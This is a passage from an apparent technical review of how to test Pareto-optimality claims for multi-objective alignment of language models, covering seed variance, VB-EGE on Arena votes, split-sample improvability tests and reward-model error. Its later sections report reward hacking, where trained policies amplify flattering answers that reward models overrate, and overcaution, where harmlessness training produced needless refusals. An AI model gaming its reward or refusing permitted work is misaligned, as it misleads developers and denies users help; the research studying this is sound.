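| MAESTRO | 11 with two rewards, 13 with three | 2,000 to 8,500 | Five seeds | On summary measures |
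| P-GAPO | 4 | 8,210 | No repeats reported | None |
| PAMA | 1 | Not given | Eight seeds for the smallest model, one for the others | On the smallest model's training curves |
| SAW | 1 | 256 posts, 3,331 tool tasks | No repeats reported | None |

Only the SAW experiments report repeated evaluation, averaging four runs for each test case. The others appear to evaluate one response per prompt.

Lee and colleagues provide the most information about uncertainty. Even their smallest test set, with 2,000 posts to summarise, is large enough to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two models if their scores have a correlation of 0.7. They report the mean and standard deviation over five seeds but don't say whether each seed is a new training run or only a new set of responses from the same model.

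The evidence that MAESTRO beats Bone Soups is much stronger on BeaverTails than on summaries. For harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, MAESTRO had a hypervolume of 10.59 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and Bone Soups had 9.48 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The difference is about ten standard errors. On summaries, MAESTRO led by only 0.008, with standard deviations of 0.111 and 0.026. That lead is less than a fifth of its standard error, so we can't tell from this experiment which method is better on summaries.

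Results also vary between seeds, so a single run could mislead. For humour and helpfulness, the hypervolume of Rewards-in-Context averaged 4.5 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.5. But hypervolume describes a whole frontier, and a developer who has chosen one trade-off needs the error at that point. Lee and colleagues do show a band of one standard deviation around the frontier in a side experiment comparing two ways of rescaling the rewards.

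The P-GAPO frontier has the opposite weakness, because it rests on many prompts but only one result at each of four weightings. Li and colleagues scored each model on 8,210 prompts, enough to detect a difference of about 0.024 standard deviations if the correlation is again 0.7, so sampling error in the prompts is a minor concern. But without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of P-GAPO's advantage over weighted-sum training comes from the method and how much from the seed.

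Their second evaluation, of GAPO itself, was far smaller. GPT-4o compared the trained models with the starting model on 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harmlessness. At the same correlation, these samples can detect differences of about 0.19 and 0.24 standard deviations, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude from this that GAPO with $p = 1$ significantly outperforms GAPO with $p = 2$, although the reward models had scored the $p = 2$ version higher on helpfulness. Samples this small could support that conclusion only if the difference were large.

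He and Maghsudi used eight seeds for PAMA's experiment with a 125-million-parameter model, but only one for the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, because of the cost. Three models with unrelated scores would all be undominated one time in six, and more often if the objectives conflict. None of the three 7-billion-parameter models dominates another, but that is only weak evidence that any of them is a good trade-off.

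In the SAW experiments, the conclusion about dominance depends on very small differences. He and colleagues had a language model score summaries of 256 posts for quality and conciseness, each out of 10:

| Training method | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 9.10 | 9.70 |
| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 9.17 | 9.77 |
| GDPO with SAW | 9.35 | 9.72 |

SAW's model dominates plain GDPO's on these averages, but it leads in conciseness by only 0.02 points. Even if the difference between the two models' scores on the same post had a standard deviation of just 0.5 points, the standard error over 256 posts would be 0.03, and it would take about 4,900 posts to detect the lead reliably. The model with gradient-based weights avoids being dominated by SAW's only because it is 0.05 points more concise, which is also too small a difference to be convincing with 256 posts. On the 800 multi-turn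 tool tasks, SAW raised the 1.5-billion-parameter GDPO model's accuracy from 2.50% to 2.63%, a difference of one task.

Larger test sets would help, and scoring a few thousand more responses usually costs much less than another training run. Publishing the scores for each prompt would cost even less. Readers could then compute the standard error of the difference between any two models on the same prompts, which they can't do from the published averages alone.

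## Statistical tests for frontier membership and for the existence of an improvement

A standard error for the difference between two models is enough to judge one comparison, but a claim about the frontier involves many comparisons, some with models that nobody has trained. Some statistical procedures limit the risk of error for the whole claim, but their assumptions differ, and a positive result doesn't always prove that a model is optimal.

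### Finding the frontier of a fixed list

Suppose a developer has $K$ trained models and wants to know which of them are undominated. Statisticians treat this as a bandit problem. Each model has an unknown average score on each of $d$ objectives, and each evaluation of a model gives one noisy observation. The developer can use the results so far to decide which model to evaluate next. In the fixed-confidence version, the procedure stops once it can identify the frontier of the $K$ models with a chosen risk of error $\delta$, such as 5%, and a good procedure does this with few evaluations.

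Kone and colleagues studied the case in which each observation gives a score on every objective. Reward models fit this case, because several of them can score the same response. Human judgements are often pairwise comparisons instead. On the Arena platform, for example, a user enters a prompt, sees two anonymous responses and picks the better one. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) designed the VB-EGE procedure for such comparisons in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*. They assume that model $i$ has a hidden quality $\theta_{i,r}$ on objective $r$, and that it beats model $j$ on that objective with probability $\sigma(\theta_{i,r} - \theta_{j,r})$. The standard loss for reward models is based on the same assumption.

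VB-EGE doesn't estimate the hidden qualities. It estimates each model's win rate against a random opponent from the list, also called a Borda score:

$$b_{i,r} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \sigma(\theta_{i,r} - \theta_{j,r}).$$

A model of higher quality is more likely to beat any given opponent, so ranking models by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by hidden quality. Dominance depends only on how the models rank on each objective, so the frontier is also the same. A win rate is easy to estimate by drawing opponents at random and counting the wins.

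VB-EGE looks for what Shan and colleagues call the strict Pareto frontier, the set of weakly Pareto-optimal models on the list. The action with values (0.8, 0.2) would stay on this frontier beside the one with values (0.8, 0.7). Shan and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that a user who cares only about the tied objective has no reason to discard either model.

### How VB-EGE decides when to stop

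VB-EGE gives each model a classification gap, which measures how easy it is to tell whether the model is on the frontier. For a dominated model, the gap is the largest margin by which some rival beats it on every objective. For an undominated model $i$, it is

$$\min_{j \ne i}\;\min\Big\{M(i,j),\;\; M(j,i)^+ + D_j\Big\}.$$

Here $M(i,j)$ is the largest lead that $i$ has over $j$ on any one objective, $M(j,i)^+$ is the largest lead of $j$ over $i$, or zero if there is none, and $D_j$ is the gap of $j$ if $j$ is dominated and zero otherwise. The first term is small if $j$ nearly dominates $i$. The second is small if $i$ nearly dominates $j$ or dominates it by a small margin. In that case $i$ must stay in the comparison, because it may be the only evidence that $j$ is dominated.

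Suppose three models have win rates of (0.7, 0.6), (0.5, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.2) on two objectives. The third model trails the first by 0.4 on both objectives, so its gap is 0.4. The other two are undominated, and each has a gap of 0.1 because the second model leads the first by only 0.1 on the second objective.

VB-EGE works in phases. In phase $s$, it adds comparisons until every unresolved model has the same number on each objective. That number is large enough for all the estimated win rates to be within $r = 2^{-(s+1)}$ of their true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole run. VB-EGE then takes the model with the largest estimated gap. If the gap exceeds $4r$, it settles that model's status, accepting it as a frontier model if no unresolved model appears to dominate it and rejecting it otherwise. It recalculates the gaps for the remaining models and repeats this step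 until no gap exceeds $4r$, then starts the next phase.

The threshold of $4r$ leaves a margin for error because the difference between two estimated win rates can be wrong by at most $2r$. A measured lead above $4r$ must therefore be real. Opponents always come from the full list, including models whose status is already settled, because the win rates would otherwise change as the list shrank.

In the example, if the estimates are close to the true values, VB-EGE rejects the last model in phase 3, where the threshold is 0.25, and decides on the other two in phase 5, where the threshold is about 0.06. With $\delta = 0.05$, the rejected model needs about 1,100 comparisons per objective and the others about 19,000 each. Sampling all three equally would have used about 18,000 more comparisons per objective on a model that was clearly dominated.

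Shan and colleagues prove that VB-EGE names the right frontier with probability at least $1-\delta$, and that the number of comparisons it needs is of order

$$\frac{dK}{\Delta^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in hidden quality. They also prove that no procedure can do much better in the worst case. Their hard case has one model with quality 0 on every objective and $K-1$ models with quality $-\Delta$. If any of those $K-1$ models had quality $+\Delta$ on just one objective, it would be on the frontier. A reliable procedure has to rule out all $d(K-1)$ of these possibilities, and each takes about $1/\Delta^2$ comparisons. For 35 models, five objectives, $\Delta = 0.1$ and a 5% risk of error, their lower bound is about 40,000 comparisons.

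The guarantee requires every gap to be positive. If two models are exactly tied on an objective, a gap can be zero, and VB-EGE might never stop. It lacks the tolerance that Kone and colleagues use, so near-ties take many samples to resolve even when users wouldn't notice the difference.

### Three of 35 models

Shan and colleagues tested VB-EGE on logged comparisons from Arena, collected up to July 2025. They kept 35 models and 73,135 comparisons in which the user had picked a winner. They sorted the comparisons into five categories of prompt, which served as the objectives: code, mathematics, creative writing, instruction following and everything else. Three models were on the frontier: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a preview of Grok 3 and the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o. If the models' scores had been unrelated across the categories, we would expect about 22 of the 35 to be undominated. The frontier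 was much smaller than that, which suggests that a model that was good in one category was usually good in the others.

VB-EGE found these three models in all 100 trials, using 87 million comparisons on average. The same procedure without elimination needed 16.5 times as many, and two other methods that sampled uniformly needed 18 and 301 times as many. The size of the reduction depends on the data. On a smaller set of eight search models with nine objectives, the best uniform method needed only 1.2 times as many comparisons as VB-EGE. In an artificial test where all the dominated models were equally hard to classify, elimination barely reduced the number of comparisons.

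Shan and colleagues drew 87 million comparisons with replacement from a log of 73,135, so each one came up many times, and they defined the true frontier as the frontier of the log itself. The experiment therefore shows that VB-EGE can efficiently recover the frontier of a known dataset, but not that the same three models would be the frontier if Arena collected new votes. The log has on average about 840 comparisons per model and objective, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.017. The smallest classification gap in the log is 0.0044, about a quarter of that standard error.

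Small changes in the analysis change which models are on the frontier. Shan and colleagues had left out ties and votes that both responses were bad, which made up 27.5% of the records for these models. When they counted each of these as half a win, a fourth model, MiniMax-M1, joined the frontier. When they instead fitted a statistical model of ties, MiniMax-M1 joined and ChatGPT-4o dropped out.

Most of the comparisons went to the closest cases. In every trial, only two models were still unresolved at the start of the ninth phase, which used 55 million of the 87 million comparisons. A developer who didn't care about differences that small could have stopped much earlier.

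With real votes, a positive result from VB-EGE would show, at the chosen confidence level, that no other model on the list is better on every objective. This is the weak form of the claim "undominated among candidates".

### Testing whether anything better exists

*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any permitted alternative improves on an algorithm already in use. The motivation comes from US federal law, which can allow a policy that harms one group more than another if it serves a legitimate purpose, but not if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. The objectives are accuracy for each of two groups and the size of the disparity between them. The method would work the same way for other objectives.

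The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that no algorithm in the permitted class is better on all three objectives by at least chosen margins. With margins of zero, rejecting it shows that the current algorithm is not even weakly Pareto-optimal. The test has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts, for example two halves.
2. Use the first part to search for a better algorithm, by any method.
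3. Use the second part to test whether this candidate beats the current algorithm on every objective.
4. Repeat the first three steps several times with new random splits.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the median p-value is below half the chosen significance level.

The split removes the selection bias that comes from choosing and judging a candidate on the same data. In the third step, Auerbach and colleagues test each objective separately with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much the results vary by chance. The candidate's p-value is the largest of the three objectives' p-values. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the candidate must pass all three. If it is not an improvement, it fails to improve on at least one objective, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive on that objective at most 5% of the time, so all three tests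 are positive at most 5% of the time.

The p-value can vary a lot from split to split, so without the median rule, an analyst who wanted a positive result could keep splitting the data until one appeared. If the splits were independent, ten attempts at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false positive. The median rule instead requires a p-value below 0.025 in at least half of the splits. When no improvement exists, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of producing such a p-value, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits do. The chance that half of them do is therefore at most 5%, even if the splits are not independent. Auerbach and colleagues also prove that, with enough splits, the median rule is harder to manipulate than a single split, even if the analyst can secretly repeat the whole procedure.

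Researchers who propose a new training method for language models have a similar incentive, since they want to show that existing models are dominated.

### A hospital algorithm that could be improved

Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to a commercial algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care-management programme. The data cover 48,784 patients, of whom 43,202 described themselves as White and 5,582 as Black. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrols the top 3%. They measured accuracy for each group as the average number of active chronic illnesses its enrolled patients had in the following year, and unfairness as the difference between the two averages.

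The researchers trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, on half of the data to predict the number of illnesses, and enrolled the 3% of patients with the highest predictions. On the other half of the data, the first of seven splits gave these results:

| Objective | Hospital's algorithm | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | 6.33 | 7.44 |
| Illnesses per enrolled White patient | 5.14 | 7.35 |
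| Difference between the groups | 1.19 | 0.09 |

The candidate was better on all three objectives in every split, and the median p-value was 0.0001, below the required 0.025. The hospital's algorithm was therefore not Pareto-optimal on these objectives. Auerbach and colleagues also tested for larger improvements by raising the margins. The data supported a 64% reduction in the disparity with no loss of accuracy, or a 9% gain in accuracy for both groups with no increase in the disparity. The measured gains in accuracy were larger, between 13% and 21% for Black patients, but part of those gains could be due to chance.

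The improvement was possible because the hospital's algorithm predicted the cost of care instead of the need for it. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by expected costs but kept the same measure of fairness, the test no longer detected an improvement.

A positive result requires few assumptions about the search. If a crude search finds a better algorithm and the test confirms it, the current algorithm can be improved. However, the proof requires a large sample, bounded scores and a candidate whose results are not almost perfectly correlated with the current algorithm's. With several splits, each split may produce a different candidate, so the test doesn't identify a single better algorithm. Auerbach and colleagues recommend rerunning the search on all the data to get a replacement.

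### Estimating the whole boundary

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, test the same kind of hypothesis by estimating the frontier directly, without searching for a candidate. Their null hypothesis is that the current algorithm lies on the frontier.

This is possible because their problem is simple. An algorithm sees a person's characteristics $x$ and chooses between two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan. It may randomise, so the achievable set $\mathcal{E}$ of expected losses for the two groups is convex. A convex set is fully described by its support function,

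$$h_{\mathcal{E}}(q) = \sup_{e \in \mathcal{E}} q \cdot e,$$

which gives the furthest that the set extends in each direction $q$. For any direction, the best algorithm simply picks the better of the two decisions for each $x$. One can therefore estimate the support function by predicting the loss from each decision and averaging the better values, without training any new algorithm.

Let $C^*$ be the set of all points, achievable or not, that are at least as good as the current algorithm on every criterion. Liu and Molinari prove that the current algorithm is on the frontier exactly when a straight line separates $C^*$ from $\mathcal{E}$. Their test statistic measures how far the estimated sets are from being separable:

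$$T = \sqrt{n}\;\inf_{q}\,\big(\hat h_{C^*}(q) + \hat h_{\mathcal{E}}(-q)\big)^2.$$

Without the fairness criterion, the expression in brackets is the shortfall from the best weighted sum, $V^*(w) - J_w(\pi)$, with $q$ as the weights $w$. The test is therefore a statistical version of the search over weights that gives the Pareto suboptimality gap.

A large value of $T$ is evidence that a better algorithm exists, but it doesn't identify one. A small value doesn't prove that the current algorithm is optimal, since the sample may be too small to reveal the difference. A failure to reject in the split-sample test doesn't prove it either, because that test's null hypothesis is also that no improvement exists. Unlike the split-sample test, Liu and Molinari's test compares the current algorithm with every possible rule based on $x$, so its result doesn't depend on how well anyone searched. But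 Auerbach and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't allow for limits on the rule as a whole, such as the hospital's 3% cap. It also needs smoothly distributed characteristics and accurate predictions of the losses.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the method to cases where accuracy and fairness use different loss functions and some outcomes are missing. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would offend on bail only if it grants bail. When outcomes are yes-or-no and fairness is measured by how often each group receives each decision, they consider the case most favourable to the current algorithm, in which it was right about every missing outcome. If the algorithm can be improved even then, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair,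 whatever the missing outcomes were.

The 2026 paper also addresses a problem that arises when the current algorithm is on the frontier. The algorithm is then the best rule for some direction, so its estimated loss and the estimated best loss are averages over the same people making the same decisions, and their errors cancel. This leaves the test statistic with almost no random variation, and the usual way of setting a critical value fails. Liu and colleagues restore the variation by randomly giving each person a weight of 0.5 in one average and 1.5 in the other, or the reverse. The test then has the intended error rate but loses some power to detect small improvements.

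### How the split-sample test could run on a language model

The papers that introduce these two tests do not apply them to language models, but a developer could adapt the one by Auerbach and colleagues. The boundary method is much harder to adapt because it relies on picking the better of two decisions for each person, and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses to each prompt.

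The developer would first fix the policy class, the reward models, the distribution of prompts and a margin for each reward. The margins should be positive because a language model that samples from its full distribution is almost never exactly optimal on the raw rewards. If the class includes all policies, the developer therefore knows without any data that some improvement exists, and the useful question is whether it is large enough to matter. Similarly, Liu and colleagues prove that, under their smoothness condition, an algorithm that randomises for more than a negligible share of people can't be on the boundary of the achievable set. The margins should also be differences instead of the percentages used in the hospital example, because reward-model scores have no natural zero.

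The developer would then split the prompts, use one half to search for a better model, and have both the candidate and the model chosen by that search answer the other half. Each bootstrap sample should draw whole prompts and keep the two models' scores on each prompt together, so that the difficulty of a prompt still cancels when the models are compared.

Suppose the second half contains 2,000 prompts, scores on each reward have a standard deviation of 1, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.7. The standard error of each difference is then about 0.017. If the candidate leads by 0.06 on helpfulness and 0.04 on harmlessness, the one-sided p-values are about 0.0003 and 0.010. The test uses the larger p-value, which is below 0.025. If this split has the median p-value, the developer can conclude that the chosen model is not Pareto-optimal. With a margin of 0.02 on both rewards,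 the p-value for harmlessness rises to 0.12, so the data don't show an improvement of that size.

Repeating the search takes the most compute. Lee and colleagues' eleven weighted-sum runs took 102 GPU-hours, so repeating them for each of seven splits would take about 714. It would take less compute to train a pool of rival policies once, on other prompts, and repeat only the choice among them. The test would still be valid, but it could find only improvements that are already in the pool, or mixtures of its members if the policy class allows mixing.

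The bootstrap may be unreliable when a candidate differs very little from the chosen model. If light fine-tuning changes only a few responses, the two models' scores are almost perfectly correlated, a case the theory excludes, and the result depends on a handful of prompts.

### Certified limits are not certified optimality

Pareto Testing, introduced in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), is meant to choose settings for a trained model that keep certain risks below fixed limits while making other quantities, such as the amount of computation, as low as possible. Despite the method's name, its guarantee is not about Pareto-optimality.

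The method splits held-out data in two. On the first part, it measures every objective for many settings, keeps those that look undominated, and orders them by how clearly they appear to meet the limits. On the second part, it tests the settings in that order. For each one, the null hypothesis is that at least one risk exceeds its limit. Testing stops at the first setting for which the method can't reject this hypothesis, and all earlier settings count as certified. The method then returns the certified settings with the best results on the remaining objectives.

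Testing in this order removes the need to correct for the number of settings. An unsafe setting can be certified only if the first unsafe setting in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee holds for finite samples and any data distribution, provided the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use.

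Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used Pareto Testing to speed up BERT, an early language model, on five text classification tasks. Three thresholds controlled how much of the input, how many layers and how many attention heads the model used, which gave 6,480 combinations. A simple correction for that many tests would have reduced the allowed chance of error for each from 10% to about 0.0015%. Pareto Testing kept the loss of accuracy within the limit at the specified confidence level, and it required the least computation of the methods with such a guarantee.

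Its tests certify that a setting's risks are below the limits, but they don't compare settings with each other, so a certified setting can still be dominated. Only the selection on the first part of the data deals with dominance, and it covers only the settings tried and has no error guarantee.

The responses A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4) show the difference. Suppose the available settings are always A, always B and always C, and the developer requires an average harmlessness of at least 0.3. With enough data, Pareto Testing certifies B and C and returns C, the more helpful of the two. But a fair coin flip between A and B averages (0.5, 0.5), so it meets the limit and dominates C. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues show that choosing at random among certified settings is safe, but their result doesn't cover this coin flip, because A fails the limit on its own and is never certified.

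Pareto Testing is still useful to a developer who cares more about meeting a limit than about optimality. For example, a test on fresh data could confirm that a model trained with Safe RLHF stays below its harm threshold.

### When no improvement turns up

Auerbach and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result from the split-sample test may mean either that no improvement of the required size exists or that the search failed to produce one the test could confirm. They prove that the second explanation disappears with unlimited data if the search is certain to converge to an improvement whenever one exists. The convergence theorems for training language models guarantee convergence only to stationary points, so they don't establish this condition.

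VB-EGE has no such ambiguity within its list, but models that nobody trained may dominate every model on it.

A failed search is stronger evidence that no improvement exists if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that an improvement of at least 0.05 on both rewards exists, and the test has a 5% false positive rate. If the search and test together would detect such an improvement 90% of the time, a negative result lowers that probability to about 10%. If they would detect it only 30% of the time, the probability falls only to about 42%.

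The developer can estimate this detection rate by running the procedure on models that are known to be dominated. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run would work, if the final model beats it by a known amount on both rewards and the search doesn't use the final model. The estimate will probably be too high, because training has already found an improvement on the checkpoint, and any improvement on the final model may be harder to find.

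## Whether optimality on reward models carries over to human preferences

A statistical test can show that one model beats another on average reward-model scores, but developers want to know whether any available model would serve people better on every objective.

### Small errors everywhere would be enough

Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average score that people would give a policy on quality $i$, and $\hat J_i(\pi)$ the average from the reward model. Suppose the two differ by at most $\eta$ for every quality and every policy in the class. Let $\pi$ be Pareto-optimal on the reward models, and let $\pi'$ be any other policy. Since $\pi'$ is not strictly better on every reward model, some $i$ has $\hat J_i(\pi') \le \hat J_i(\pi)$. For that $i$,

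$$J_i(\pi') \;\le\; \hat J_i(\pi') + \eta \;\le\; \hat J_i(\pi) + \eta \;\le\; J_i(\pi) + 2\eta.$$

So no policy beats $\pi$ by more than $2\eta$ on all the true objectives at once. This limit can't be lowered in general. For example, if $\eta = 0.1$ and two policies both score (0.5, 0.5) on the reward models, people might score one (0.4, 0.4) and the other (0.6, 0.6), a difference of $2\eta$ on each objective.

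Part of the error usually cancels when two policies are compared. Let $e_i(\pi) = \hat J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi)$ be the amount by which the reward model overrates a policy. For the same $i$, the true lead of $\pi'$ over $\pi$ is at most $e_i(\pi) - e_i(\pi')$. This bound is zero if the reward model overrates every policy by 0.3, and it is positive only if the model overrates the chosen policy $\pi$ more than the alternative $\pi'$.

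### Training seeks out overrated responses

The condition has to hold for every policy, including the ones that training produces. Developers usually check a reward model on ordinary responses, where it may look far more accurate than it would on responses from those trained policies.

Suppose people would score every response to a prompt 0 on both qualities. The reward models also score every response 0, except for one kind of long, flattering answer, which they score 1 on both. These answers make up one in a thousand of the reference model's responses, so the average error on the reference model is 0.001. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$ multiplies their probability, relative to other responses, by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, they make up 0.7% of the policy's responses, and the average error is 0.007. At $\beta = 0.1$, they make up 96%, and the average error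 is 0.96.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part. Both enter the exponent of the best policy, so training amplifies both. The paper gives an example in which training makes people accept the answers less often.

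In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that wrong reward scores hardly matter if the responses that receive them are improbable enough at the start of training. The proof covers simple softmax policies trained on one prompt with exact gradients, and longer training requires a lower starting probability. If errors are at most 1 and response features have length at most 1, their formula guarantees that every probability stays within 0.05 of its value under the true reward for one unit of training time, provided the wrongly scored responses start below about one in 220,000. For two units, the limit is about one in 5 billion.

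Stopping training early can therefore keep a policy from exploiting errors in the reward models. This complicates any attempt to prove optimality, because the protection shrinks as the policy approaches the exact optimum on those models.

Shang and colleagues also show that underrating a mediocre response can speed up training. For example, a model might answer C = (0.4, 0.4) 98% of the time, and A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1) 1% of the time each. If the reward models wrongly give C zero on both qualities, the gradient towards A and B is five times as large. The frontier for randomising policies stays the same because C was not on it. Here $\eta$ is 0.4, so the $2\eta$ limit of 0.8 is far too pessimistic.

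A developer can't get $\eta$ from a reward-model benchmark either. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model scores the best response highest. Shang and colleagues developed versions that account for how much each mistake harms training. These typically predicted a language model's quality after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

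### Harmlessness ahead of helpfulness

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic's researchers ran into this problem in 2022. Early in the project, many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. The models' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the comparison data, where the reward model had few training examples, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range.

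The researchers traced this to how they collected the data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. A flat refusal was enough to score very well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

They also split their comparison data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained language models against one reward model and scored them with both. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. The researchers warned that the halves could share errors, which this test would miss. The reward models' predictions also did not match crowdworkers' comparisons of successive versions of a model.

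Tanwar and Atanasova report that, as of October 2026, developers had trained more than 501 public reward models on the data from that project, known as HH-RLHF. In their experiments, reward models trained for harmlessness did worse than those trained for helpfulness on tests where the right behaviour was to answer rather than refuse.

Lee and colleagues re-scored their models with reward models that had not been used in training. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness reward used in training had rewarded needless refusals. As the weight on harmlessness rose past the middle of the range, every method's models got worse on both new scores, so a model that had looked like a cautious trade-off in training was dominated by a more balanced one. The frontier of Rewards-in-Context also fell well inside the others, and BeaverTails gave a cleaner comparison.

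### Frontiers under a different judge

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures over-optimisation by the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a held-out reward model's score. For a frontier, variation in this gap across models matters most, because the models' order can't change without it.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF with 4-billion-parameter reward models. Because human raters are costly, they evaluated the results with 32-billion-parameter reward models instead. Their method prepares a model for best-of-N sampling with $N = 4$. With best-of-4 sampling, its frontier lay beyond that of standard training. Without best-of-4 sampling, standard training was at least as good, which makes sense because it optimises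 the plain averages directly.

The advantage therefore holds on scores that training did not optimise. This is better evidence about human preferences than the training scores alone, but a larger reward model may share many of the smaller one's errors, especially if both were trained on the same comparisons.

Tan and colleagues scored the same models with the reward models used in training and with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge. These are the averages for their 8-billion-parameter models, with the two single-reward models named after the quality on which the reward models rate them higher:

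| Model | Reward models: helpful, harmless | Judge: helpful, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward, harmless | −0.35, 1.12 | 3.57, 8.71 |
| Single reward, helpful | 1.91, −1.23 | 5.79, 8.47 |
| Rewarded soups | −0.68, −0.09 | 4.03, 8.33 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.42, −0.10 | 4.41, 8.56 |
| GAPO | 1.72, −0.33 | 5.18, 8.87 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 1.93, 0.18 | 5.71, 9.28 |

Under the reward models' scores, the model trained only on the harmlessness reward is undominated because it has the highest harmlessness score. Under the judge's scores, GAPO and Tan and colleagues' method both dominate it. Its harmlessness score goes from 0.94 above that of Tan and colleagues' method to 0.57 below. Individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.5 under both the reward models and the judge, so this reversal is unlikely to be noise unless the test set was very small. The same reversal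 occurred with Tan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models.

The helpful single-reward model moves the other way, from dominated to undominated, but only because of helpfulness differences of 0.02 and 0.08, which are too small to trust. The judge is also a language model and may be biased. The harmless model's reversal shows that at least one set of scores is wrong about it, and only human ratings could show which.

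Some claims have not been checked against human ratings. *PEO* (Liu, 2025) averages specialised models, as rewarded soups do, then moves the result further in the directions that training had moved those models. On one set of prompts, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score from 1.5 to 12.8, while the best rival scored 5.2. Liu scored the responses with the reward and cost models released with BeaverTails and reported no human ratings. The model may be that much more helpful, but exploiting the reward model could also produce a score so far above its rivals'.

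### The case for comparing at a fixed distance

Researchers who rely on reward-model frontiers can argue that reward-model errors matter less when all the models being compared have moved equally far from the reference model. Takakura and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to hold every model at a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference.

A standard inequality, due to Pinsker, supports them up to a point. Let $W$ be the difference between a reward model's largest and smallest error on any response. If two policies are both within a divergence $K$ of the reference model, then

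$$|e_i(\pi) - e_i(\pi')| \;\le\; W\sqrt{2K}.$$

If a policy is Pareto-optimal on the reward models among all policies within that distance, none of them can beat it by more than $W\sqrt{2K}$ on every true objective. This limit is $0.2\,W$ at $K = 0.02$, but at $K = 0.5$ it reaches $W$, which holds for any two policies and is therefore uninformative. Divergences in Anthropic's 2022 runs were typically below 100, so even a run well inside that range could have a divergence far above 0.5, too large for this guarantee to be useful.

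In practice the errors may cancel more than the inequality guarantees. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* reports that different training methods for image generators led to similar kinds of collapse when they used the same reward model. If two methods exploit the same weakness to the same degree, both scores are too high, but the comparison between them is still fair.

Two models that diverge equally from the reference model may still exploit the reward model to different degrees. One may use the divergence to give better answers and the other to give longer ones, and if the reward model favors length, a reader can't tell from the scores which did which. Shi and colleagues wrote that "solely showing higher rewards is not a complete argument" for a new method. They could not measure their own method's divergence, because greedy decoding gives no distribution to compare,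 so they published sample responses instead.

Others rely only on judgements that were not used in training. According to Anthropic, the rigorous test is to have crowdworkers compare versions of the model from different points in training, which is slow and expensive. Shan and colleagues find the Pareto frontier from people's votes instead of reward models, but telling similarly rated models apart can take millions of votes.

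Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show why gains on a reward model may not carry over to human preferences. For open-ended questions, they trained and evaluated with the same reward model, ArmoRM. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method of adjusting reward weights during training scored about 0.6 points out of 100 higher than fixed weights. The higher score could come from better answers or from features that ArmoRM overrates. Yuan and colleagues say that their method doesn't validate the rewards and is no substitute for human evaluation.

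A developer can combine reward-model scores with human ratings. One model's true lead over another equals its lead on the reward model minus how much more the reward model overrates it than the other. Scoring thousands of responses by machine gives the lead on the reward model, and people need to rate only enough responses to estimate the difference in error. If the standard deviation of that difference across prompts is half that of people's scores, a quarter as many human ratings give the same precision. This works only if people rate responses from the trained models, because ratings of the reference model's responses would miss the reward-model errors that the trained models learned to exploit.

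### What a missing objective does

Even perfectly accurate reward models can leave out something people care about, such as honesty. A language model that is dominated on the existing rewards may be Pareto-optimal once the missing quality is included. For example, adding a third reward that only C receives makes always answering C Pareto-optimal.

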